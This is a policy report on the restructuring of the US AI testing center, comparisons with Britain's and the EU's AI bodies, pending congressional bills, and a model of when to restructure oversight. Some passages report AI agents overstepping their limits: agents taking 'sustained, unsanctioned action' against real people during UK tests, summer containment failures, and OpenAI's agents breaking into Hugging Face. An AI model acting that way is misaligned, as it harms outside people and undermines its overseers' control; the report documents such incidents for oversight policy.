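| June 2025 | It becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new mission | New name, new policy |
| April 2026 | A new director loses the job within days | Leadership |
| April 2026 | Two White House officials begin to co-manage it | Reporting line |
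| May 2026 | It announces new testing agreements with developers | Policy |
| June 2026 | Officials tell it to pause public reports on its model reviews | Policy |
| July 2026 | The next director resigns | Leadership |
| Autumn 2026 | It becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | New name |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take three of its senior officials | Reporting line, transfer |

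### A new name and a new mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the center under its second name in June 2025 and said it would no longer hold innovators back. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center kept testing models, although many people had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

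The change in the center's mission mattered more than the change in its name. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented five focus areas to NIST's advisers: spreading AI through the economy, helping other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries (NIST, 2026). None covers assessing whether American models are dangerous, although the center was also doing that.

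The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers such testing, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. But it also makes the center the industry's main contact in government and gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest when it leased the seabed to oil companies and also inspected their rigs. The center's conflict is milder because it collects no money from AI companies, but its duty to promote the industry still gives it a reason to test leniently.

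### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Accounts differ on whether Burns ever started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites sources who said the department picked someone else while Burns was completing the paperwork to join. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said that Burns started on a Monday and was forced out by the White House that Thursday. They said officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

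Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. During his three months as director, the center announced its new agreements with developers on May 5, and the White House came to rely on the center's tests as a main way to decide which models were a real advance in hacking and other dangerous skills, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

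Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. The department had not filled the post by November 8, when ABC News ran an Associated Press article on the center. NIST director Arvind Raman, who had joined NIST three weeks before Fall left, was also running the center.

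Between Burns's first day and November 8, the center had a director of its own for about 13 weeks out of 29. AI time horizons roughly doubled between Fall's resignation and the Associated Press report, based on the doubling time METR measured in November. A testing team can run without a director for a while because the testers know what to do. But an acting head who has another agency to run will find it much harder to negotiate with a developer that wants to withdraw access, or with a White House office that wants the team's staff.

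All of this turnover could have happened even if the center had kept its original name and mission. If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because of a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic.

### The halt to public reports

In spring 2026 the White House began to worry about the hacking skills of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Officials drafted an executive order on testing advanced models, but Trump withdrew it hours before a planned signing ceremony. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, relays reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had talked Trump out of signing. Sacks argued in part that leading developers had already agreed to let the center test their models. So a weak oversight body can do some harm if people can cite it as a reason not to create a stronger one.

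Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, and several other officials. Some people in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

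The Journal also reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was co-managing the center by then.

The new classified process started alongside the existing center, but this was not dual running, because the center lost part of its public role before anyone had shown that the new process worked. The center was still expected to test for the government.

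There was a reasonable case for more secrecy. Officials feared that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on how a model's safeguards fail could help them. But a summary can leave out the dangerous details. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported a role for the NSA, sent the White House a letter on June 26 asking it to let the center publish as much as it safely could (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on the center's findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

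The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong. The list of the center's news kept by NIST includes several items from after the June halt:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July
- a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the same month
- an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August
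- guidance on AI incidents, in October
- a draft on how to measure how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027

Evaluations of American models are missing, but the halt may have made little difference, because all the model evaluations that the list describes since the 2025 renaming appear to be of Chinese models. The latest evaluation of an American model seems to be a joint test with Britain, done under the center's first name. The public had therefore learned little from the center about American models for more than a year before June 2026, and the halt mainly ruled out future reports on them.

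The GLM-5.2 assessment is also some of the best available evidence of what the center could still do during a turbulent summer. Z.ai released the model on June 16, and the center finished testing it on July 8. It published the results on July 17, three days before news of Fall's resignation. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

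The assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that the center was still functioning and that its testers still had their skills. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so the center needed no one's permission to test it. The assessment therefore gives no evidence on whether American companies were still sharing unreleased models as freely as before.

The October guidance is better evidence about working relationships, because the center wrote it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It came out only a few months after that summer's containment failures. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents may take serious actions nobody told them to take. The practices include designing technical controls, shutting an agent down and notifying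 the government. The tenth is to share information publicly, although the center had to keep some of its own findings private.

### Closer to the White House

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the federal government, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. An earlier executive order had told the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. That order probably explains the center's third name. The NSA's AI security center changed its name in the same way, so the third name is little evidence of anyone's plans for the testers.

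The plan to move three of the center's senior officials emerged eight days later. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office. A White House official quoted in the report, which Reuters relayed, said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. The informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described in November could be the plan's first step or a milder replacement for it.

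The coordination problems may have come from Lutnick's decision in April to invite Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. By October the center had an acting director at NIST, a commerce secretary above him, two co-managers in the White House, and a new AI czar, Jay Clayton, who was supposed to coordinate everyone. A tester with an alarming result might not know whom to call first. FEMA's staff had the same problem after Hurricane Katrina, when they had only two federal officials in the field to choose between.

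British experience supports the hope that moving closer to the White House will bring the center influence and money, since the Frontier AI Taskforce gained a lot from the prime minister's interest. Frazier describes an American precedent in which Congress created a special trade representative in 1962 because it thought the State Department let foreign policy interfere with trade. Congress later gave the post responsibility for trade policy, along with more money and legal authority.

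The trade representative grew powerful because Congress kept adding duties and funds by law, but the center would depend on two officials whose own influence is uncertain. Cairncross's office has 85 staff, and Trump's budget proposed cutting its funding by $3 million. Cairncross, who told the Senate he had no technical background in cybersecurity, reportedly learned about the withdrawal of the May draft order no earlier than anyone else. Frazier cites an older criticism that the office's power depends almost entirely on how close its director is to the president. Moving the managers of three testers there would not necessarily bring them closer to the president.

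The halt to public reports makes critics' worry about softened findings more credible, because Cairncross helped order it and would be one of the three officials' new bosses. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but outsiders are less likely to notice such a change when the center publishes less.

So far, the loss is clearer than the gain. The center has less freedom to publish than it had in May, and three senior people may leave a small unit. The extra money had not arrived by November, when the budget was still $10 million. That could change quickly if Trump decided that testing mattered, but he could reverse the decision just as quickly.

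### Britain's institute after its new name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States first renamed its own institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It stayed in the same department and gained no new legal powers.

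UK AISI's output grew after its name changed. It had tested 16 models by January 2025, and the total passed 30 during the following year. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across two years of tests. In a review of 2025, it also described a new research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Developers evidently did not use the new name as a reason to renegotiate or withdraw.

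UK AISI also disclosed that during one of its routine tests of hacking skills in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations, and it described how it was responding. A body that worried mainly about its political survival would have had good reason to keep quiet, as staff do in the repeatedly restructured Norwegian agencies that the Antwerp researchers studied.

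These figures and announcements come from the institute itself, and the number of models tested doesn't show how thorough each test was. The institute's remit also narrowed when its name changed, so someone who thinks AI bias is a serious danger could fairly say that Britain lost some oversight capacity. But that loss came from a choice about priorities, which the government could have made without changing the name.

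Britain's institute and the US center both kept testing after their first renaming, which suggests that a new name alone disrupts little. They diverged mainly in 2026, and by then their circumstances were very different. The British budget is about $80 million a year, eight times the American one. An institute with that much money can lose two or three senior people and still have others who can do their work. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of White House co-managers on the US center from the effect of having $70 million less a year.

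### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on research funding and industrial policy rather than on checking advanced models. The office is not independent, since it is part of the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment.

Unlike the other two, it has a law to enforce. Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had legal duties since August 2, 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to begin a year later. These powers include demanding documents, evaluating a model, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older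 models into compliance.

The powers were thus due two years after the act came into force in August 2024. In the second of those years, companies had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. This gave the Commission time to prepare, as the European Central Bank had before it began supervising banks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the start of its powers over general-purpose models. It also proposed that the AI Office alone supervise some AI products instead of national authorities, including products built by the company that made the underlying model.

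That proposal would be a kind of restructuring, and the office should be better able than the US center to survive it. Developers' legal duties would continue during the change, as British banks' duties did while the FSA was closing, and the Commission could later fine developers for failing to meet them in that period. But after only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to judge how well the office uses its powers.

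| | US AI center | Britain's institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | Due from August 2026 |
| Main changes since 2025 | Two new names, a new mission and White House co-managers | New name and narrower remit | Enforcement powers; wider role proposed |
| What it could lose most easily | Staff and voluntary access | Voluntary access | Staff |

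### Separating the causes

Congress allotted the American center up to $10 million in 2024, before it was renamed or moved, so the restructuring did not cause its small budget. A small budget does, however, make departures harder to absorb.

Officials halted the center's public reports because they wanted more secrecy about dangerous abilities, and they could have given the same order to a center with one manager and a permanent director. Co-management may have made the order easier to give, since Cairncross already helped run the center. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's contradictory views on regulating AI, its cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests. The Brennan Center often criticizes Trump, but contradictory policy fits the events of that spring fairly well. The White House gave the center's tests more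 weight in May, and within weeks officials told it to stop publishing reviews.

The clearest effect of restructuring is therefore confusion about who is in charge. It began with co-management in April and had become an argument for another restructuring by October. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the center, but without figures it is impossible to tell how many people left because of the reorganization, the policy, or higher pay at an AI company. The main changes of 2026 all came within about seven months, so timing doesn't help separate their effects either.

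Three bodies in different political systems don't provide enough evidence for a general estimate of transition loss. Three numbers from each body would be more useful than additional cases: the share of technical staff who stay for a year after a change, the number of unreleased models the body tests, and the time each test takes. The center spent 22 days on GLM-5.2, and a series of similar figures from before and after April 2026 would show whether the center had slowed down.

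Even so, the US center could lose working relationships with AI developers that its budget does not reflect. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, through two name changes and several changes of leadership. OpenAI publicly called for strengthening the center the week before it became known that the center's reports had been halted. These relationships took years to build and would not automatically transfer to the White House with three officials.

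## Bills for a new US AI regulator and how long each would take

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have established the US AI center in law and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. Seven weeks later they introduced a shorter bill that would instead make a new Commerce Department official the regulator, with 180 days to write the main rules. This bill did not mention the center.

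By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals for a regulator that could block dangerous models, including a revised version of that bill. How soon such a regulator could act depends on which power it uses. The commerce secretary could sign an order halting a model on the day a law passed, but testing the model first would require specialists the government would still have to find.

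### A new office or the existing center

The opening part of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), covered the center. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it borrowed the text of an older bipartisan bill, under which the commerce secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and rival AI systems. The draft authorized $100 million for the center in each budget year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. An authorization only permits Congress to provide the money later, so the center might have received much less.

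The draft instead ran into trouble because it would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but harmful on balance because of those overrides. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed it into the FRONTIER Act, a July bill that blocked only new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases.

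The cuts also removed the center. In U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a single line among the definitions creates the new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". Within 180 days of the law passing, this official would have to issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for the safety plans that large developers must publish
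- licensing and supervision of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess the largest developers
- criteria for deciding when a developer has changed a model or a safety plan enough to trigger new duties

One early critic of the bill pointed out that it gave the under secretary nearly all the work without setting up an office, authorizing money or granting special hiring power, and with very little power to charge fees. The critic also thought the 180-day deadline would be harder to meet by starting a new office than by giving the job to the center.

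The deadline looks unrealistic. Federal law requires an agency to publish such rules in draft and consider public comments. If the comment period lasts 60 days, four months remain for appointing the under secretary, hiring staff, writing three sets of rules and answering the comments. LawAI found that even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, so many of the new staff would arrive around the time the rules were due.

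The same critic also expected little from the center because it had just lost its director. The critic mainly objected to founding a regulator without funding, and $100 million would have resolved much of that objection whichever office received the money.

The center may be absent because Obernolte's separate bill to write it into law was already moving through the House. If Congress passed both bills, the testers would stay where they were while another official regulated. That is close to the recommendation of people who want to add capacity first. But the same department would then have a funded testing center and an unfunded regulator, and Congress would still need to make them work together.

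The method of appointment is also unusual, because the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. Skipping confirmation could save months and would avoid the kind of Senate block that delayed the consumer bureau's new powers. But a secretary who can appoint someone alone can usually dismiss them alone, and the center had already lost two directors in four months.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the July bill unusually promising and noted that it generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Other supporters liked the private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backed the bill, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but competing verifiers could. If the verifiers did the technical work, the under secretary could manage with lawyers and a few experts, and a small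 office would make more sense.

Congress also got from a 269-page draft to a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post from July. A short bill is easier to agree on, and funding is one of the easier things to leave for later.

Trahan released the revised FRONTIER Act in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the two main changes are a federal minimum that states can exceed and the addition of self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks the bill covers. Both changes are substantial, but neither staffs the under secretary's office. The critic's objection still applies unless the revised bill also funds that office and lets it hire quickly.

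### Who would examine the models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ most over who examines a model and what happens if nobody has examined it yet.

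The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text required a developer to hire a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety plan, management and precautions were adequate, and could access unredacted records at any time. This review is closer to an audit than to a red-team exercise. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

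Verifiers would also need time before they could start work. They can't get licenses until the licensing rules exist, and then they must submit a detailed plan of their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Even if the under secretary met the 180-day deadline, the first full assessments would probably come about a year after the law passed. The verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the US AI center, and could pay more.

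Each developer would choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the July text would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified prove too dangerous, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another plan that relied on private assessors, argued that with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. It also warned that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the US AI center has enough staff to keep up with new models.

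Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It also relies on private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator were not ready, they would have to wait unless Congress delayed the requirement or allowed temporary approvals, and companies would presumably lobby for both. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model while the new office was still hiring. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, officials would have something to build on.

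The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Putting ten evaluators at each of five companies would require 50 specialists. At $200,000 each, their salaries alone would use up the center's present budget. Hashim and colleagues describe the regulator as new but write that some of its powers would belong to the existing center, which they call CAISI. The SAFE AI Act therefore seems to build its regulator around the center, which would at least keep the existing testers.

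### Emergency orders first, most other powers later

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Emergency orders need few staff, while the other measures require time to draft safety standards, take public comment, hire evaluators and get them security clearances, and let companies comply. The European Central Bank took a year to prepare to supervise banks that national authorities already supervised, so 18 months is not obviously slow for a job nobody has done before. Hashim and colleagues still consider the wait the draft's biggest problem because AI is changing so fast.

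For those 18 months, the secretary would be able to stop a model but would have few new people to say which one to stop. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act shows how much evidence an order might require:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
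2. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewing it takes a new finding.
3. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, so it would probably contest any order it thought was weakly justified. In the first months no licensed verifier could supply evidence, so the secretary would depend on the US AI center, the intelligence agencies or the developer's own reports. A law that starts with emergency powers therefore makes the existing testers more valuable during the transition, so moving them then would be a poor idea.

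The July text also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This was risky because the government would have given up its other options from the first day, when the new office was least able to replace them.

Emergency powers are also the part that Congress is most likely to pass without the rest. A House bill unveiled after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty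 of care for AI companies, but their draft would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Without testers, a kill switch is better than nothing if a disaster is already visible, but it would do little about a model whose dangers nobody has noticed.

Congress could bring forward two of the slower measures, liability and the reporting of serious incidents, and keep the 18-month wait for evaluators and standards. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or organizations. Courts would enforce this, so it could start before the regulator hires anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that the principle is hard to turn into a workable standard. Reporting serious incidents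 needs relatively few staff, so it could also start early.

### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these proposals to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The center could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on what goes into building them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

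If a developer had to promise that its best model's time horizon would no more than double in six months, the center would have to measure the horizon at the start and end of that period. METR's estimates are often too uncertain to show whether it had doubled or tripled. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power used for training, are easier to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so capabilities could still grow quickly. The human oversight requirement may be the most practical of the three, because an evaluator inside the company could see whether people were really deciding which experiments to run.

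Like a halt, a limit on growth would help most while the regulator was getting ready. But it would probably take 18 months, so it would start just as the regulator became ready. A temporary limit on computing power could start sooner, although the government would still need people to check compliance.

Representative George Whitesides has proposed a much smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. His office says it would direct the existing center to track how far AI systems are developing their successors without human help, and let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The bill would not require a new office, so the monitoring could begin within months. But if Congress provided no extra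 money, the center would have to take staff away from its tests.

### Proposals outside the Commerce Department

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to rely on existing agencies rather than create a new federal body to make rules for AI. This avoids the delay of setting up a new body and the losses of a transition, but leaves the center without power to demand an unreleased model. Later that year the White House became interested in an industry-funded watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA's members pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

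A private watchdog could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and would not need annual funding from Congress. It might also start fairly quickly. FINRA's forerunner registered with the government in 1939, a year after Congress passed the law allowing it. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, while an AI watchdog might have about five large ones. Each would pay perhaps a fifth of the watchdog's budget, so it could depend on each one even more than the Office of Thrift Supervision did on Washington Mutual. The watchdog would also need a competent government supervisor, so the specialists at the US AI center would still be needed.

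The administration has meanwhile acted quickly without legislation. Its Super Intelligence Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A later administration could drop that requirement just as quickly.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put an AI evaluation program in the Energy Department, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The department already runs laboratories that do classified weapons research, which could save time on security clearances. But unless the law divided the work clearly, the government would have two testing programs competing for the same experts and access to models.

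The most drastic proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) covered the bill in September, and *Reason* reported in November that it would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Building a department would probably take longer than any of the other plans, judging by the Department of Homeland Security, which opened quickly but spent about ten years combining its agencies. That delay would be less dangerous if the government could enforce the pause before the new department was ready.

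Some of the lead times below are estimates. The FRONTIER Act entries come from the July text.

| Proposal | Main powers | Funding | Lead time | Existing US AI center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Oversight of leading developers | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029 | Probably months for testing, longer for rules | Written into law and expanded |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders, rules for safety plans, licenses for verifiers | None authorized | Orders apparently at once; rules in 6 months; first safety plans and audits in 12 | Not mentioned |
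| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Would need money from Congress | At least as long as it takes to license verifiers, unless officials can use existing arrangements | Probably separate from the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency orders, safety standards, evaluators inside companies, limits on growth | Would need money from Congress | Orders almost at once; most other measures in 18 months | Apparently gains the new powers |
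| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Requests for developers' internal figures | Would need money from Congress | Probably months | Gains new duties |
| Industry-funded watchdog | Rules for its members | Fees from AI companies | Perhaps a year after a law | Could help to supervise it |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | A role in enforcing a ban and a pause | Would need money from Congress | Probably years | Probably absorbed |
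| Existing agencies only | Nothing new | Nothing new | None | Unchanged |

### When the waiting would begin

None of the time periods in these bills has started. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on July 23. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September to amend it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

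Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the stronger proposals. Those proposals will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor so far. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, that the bill's sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. If it became law on July 1, 2027, which would be quick, most of its measures would take effect on January 1, 2029. A new president would take office less than three weeks later and could replace the commerce secretary and the evaluators' managers, and perhaps change the policy.

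A faster bill could be worse. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. An unfunded FRONTIER Act could have the same effect, since legislators might think they had dealt with the problem once they had created the under secretary's post.

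Congress could increase the center's funding in its next spending bill without choosing among these bills. It already funds the center without a law establishing it. The added money would pay for more testers, who would be at work before Congress had decided who should regulate AI. Most of the plans in the table would need them.

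## When to build relative to expected capability jumps

The bills before Congress would give a new AI regulator between 180 days and 18 months to get ready. Developers will release more capable models in that time, some of which may change what oversight has to cover. Whether a government should restructure its oversight body now, later or not at all depends on how much capacity it would lose, for how long, and how long the improvement would last. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

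### A simple model

Suppose a restructuring removes a share $d$ of a body's capacity for $T$ months. After that, the body has more capacity than it started with, by a share $g$, until month $L$, when AI has changed so much that the new design no longer helps. If every month of oversight is equally valuable, the restructuring pays when

$$g(L - T) > dT$$

Suppose a body loses 40% of its capacity for a year and then has 50% more capacity than it started with, so $d = 0.4$, $T = 12$ and $g = 0.5$. The loss is 4.8 months of the old body's work. If the new design lasts until month 36, the gain is 12 months of work, and the restructuring is clearly worthwhile. If AI makes the design obsolete by month 20, the gain is only 4 months, and the government should have left the body alone. The break-even point is just under 22 months.

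Some laws go out of date even faster. Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

### When danger is rising

If danger grows, oversight can prevent more harm in later months than in earlier ones. Suppose the harm that a body could prevent doubles every year, and call the first year's preventable harm one unit. The transition then lets through 0.40 units of harm that the body would otherwise have prevented. Preventable harm between months 12 and 20 comes to 1.17 units, so 50% more capacity prevents an additional 0.59 units. The restructuring now prevents more harm than it allows even if the design lasts only 20 months, and the break-even point falls to about 18 months.

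Rising danger can also favor starting sooner. Suppose the design will be obsolete at month 36 no matter when the government begins. Starting now gives a net gain of 2.6 units, while starting a year later gives only 1.2, because the transition loss doubles and the government gets one less year of benefit.

This result depends on the fixed end date. If a new design lasted 36 months from whenever work on it began, starting a year later would give 5.2 units, because the body would be at its best when the danger was greater. The real situation is probably between these two cases. Some future AI systems may make any present design obsolete, but a design drafted later will reflect more knowledge of what AI can do.

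Faster AI progress therefore strengthens the case for restructuring by making later months more valuable, but weakens it by shortening the life of the design. If a design can survive three capability jumps and jumps come once a year, it lasts 36 months. If they come three times a year, it lasts only 12 months and is obsolete by the time the transition ends.

### When waiting is better

Waiting makes sense if danger is about to fall. With the numbers above, a short delay is worthwhile if danger at the end of the transition would be less than 44% of its level at the start. Japan's nuclear regulator had roughly that advantage, because nearly all the reactors were idle. AI danger is unlikely to fall that far within a year unless a government enforces a pause.

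A capability jump expected during the transition is a reason to wait only if the danger it adds is temporary. Suppose danger is constant except that a new model, due in month 6, makes it ten times as high for three months, until software companies have patched the holes that the model can find. Starting now would then lose 3.6 months' worth of work overall, while waiting until month 9, when the peak has passed, would gain 2.7. If the new model instead doubled the danger permanently, starting now would gain 16.8 months' worth of work, and waiting until month 9 would gain only 5.4.

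Preparation can also justify a delay. A government might spend six months preparing while the old body works at full strength, and so cut the transition from twelve months to six. The new body would be ready on the same day as without the delay, and the loss would be halved. If the same reduction took a year of preparation, starting at once would be slightly better. In this example, each month of preparation has to shorten the transition by more than about 17 days to justify the delay.

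Finally, the design may improve during a delay. Waiting six months is worthwhile here only if it raises the eventual gain from 50% to more than 67%. That is a large improvement to expect from six months of observation alone, and a small trial might teach more.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies adopting AI, where investing early can lock a company into a system that soon goes out of date. It finds no general rule in favor of either moving early or waiting. A trial is worthwhile when its lessons will still be useful with the next generation of AI; otherwise, waiting is better. For an oversight body, experience in negotiating access would probably remain useful, while a set of tests for this year's models might not. The comparison is limited because a company suffers much of the harm from its own delay, whereas a government's delay harms the public.

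### Preparations that can wait for better AI

Another possible reason to wait is that some oversight work may become much easier as AI improves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider which preparations people can leave to future AI systems. They think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that work AI will soon do far better can wait. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI is about to speed up the search dramatically. They would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, though they want at least a few people to become experts in it.

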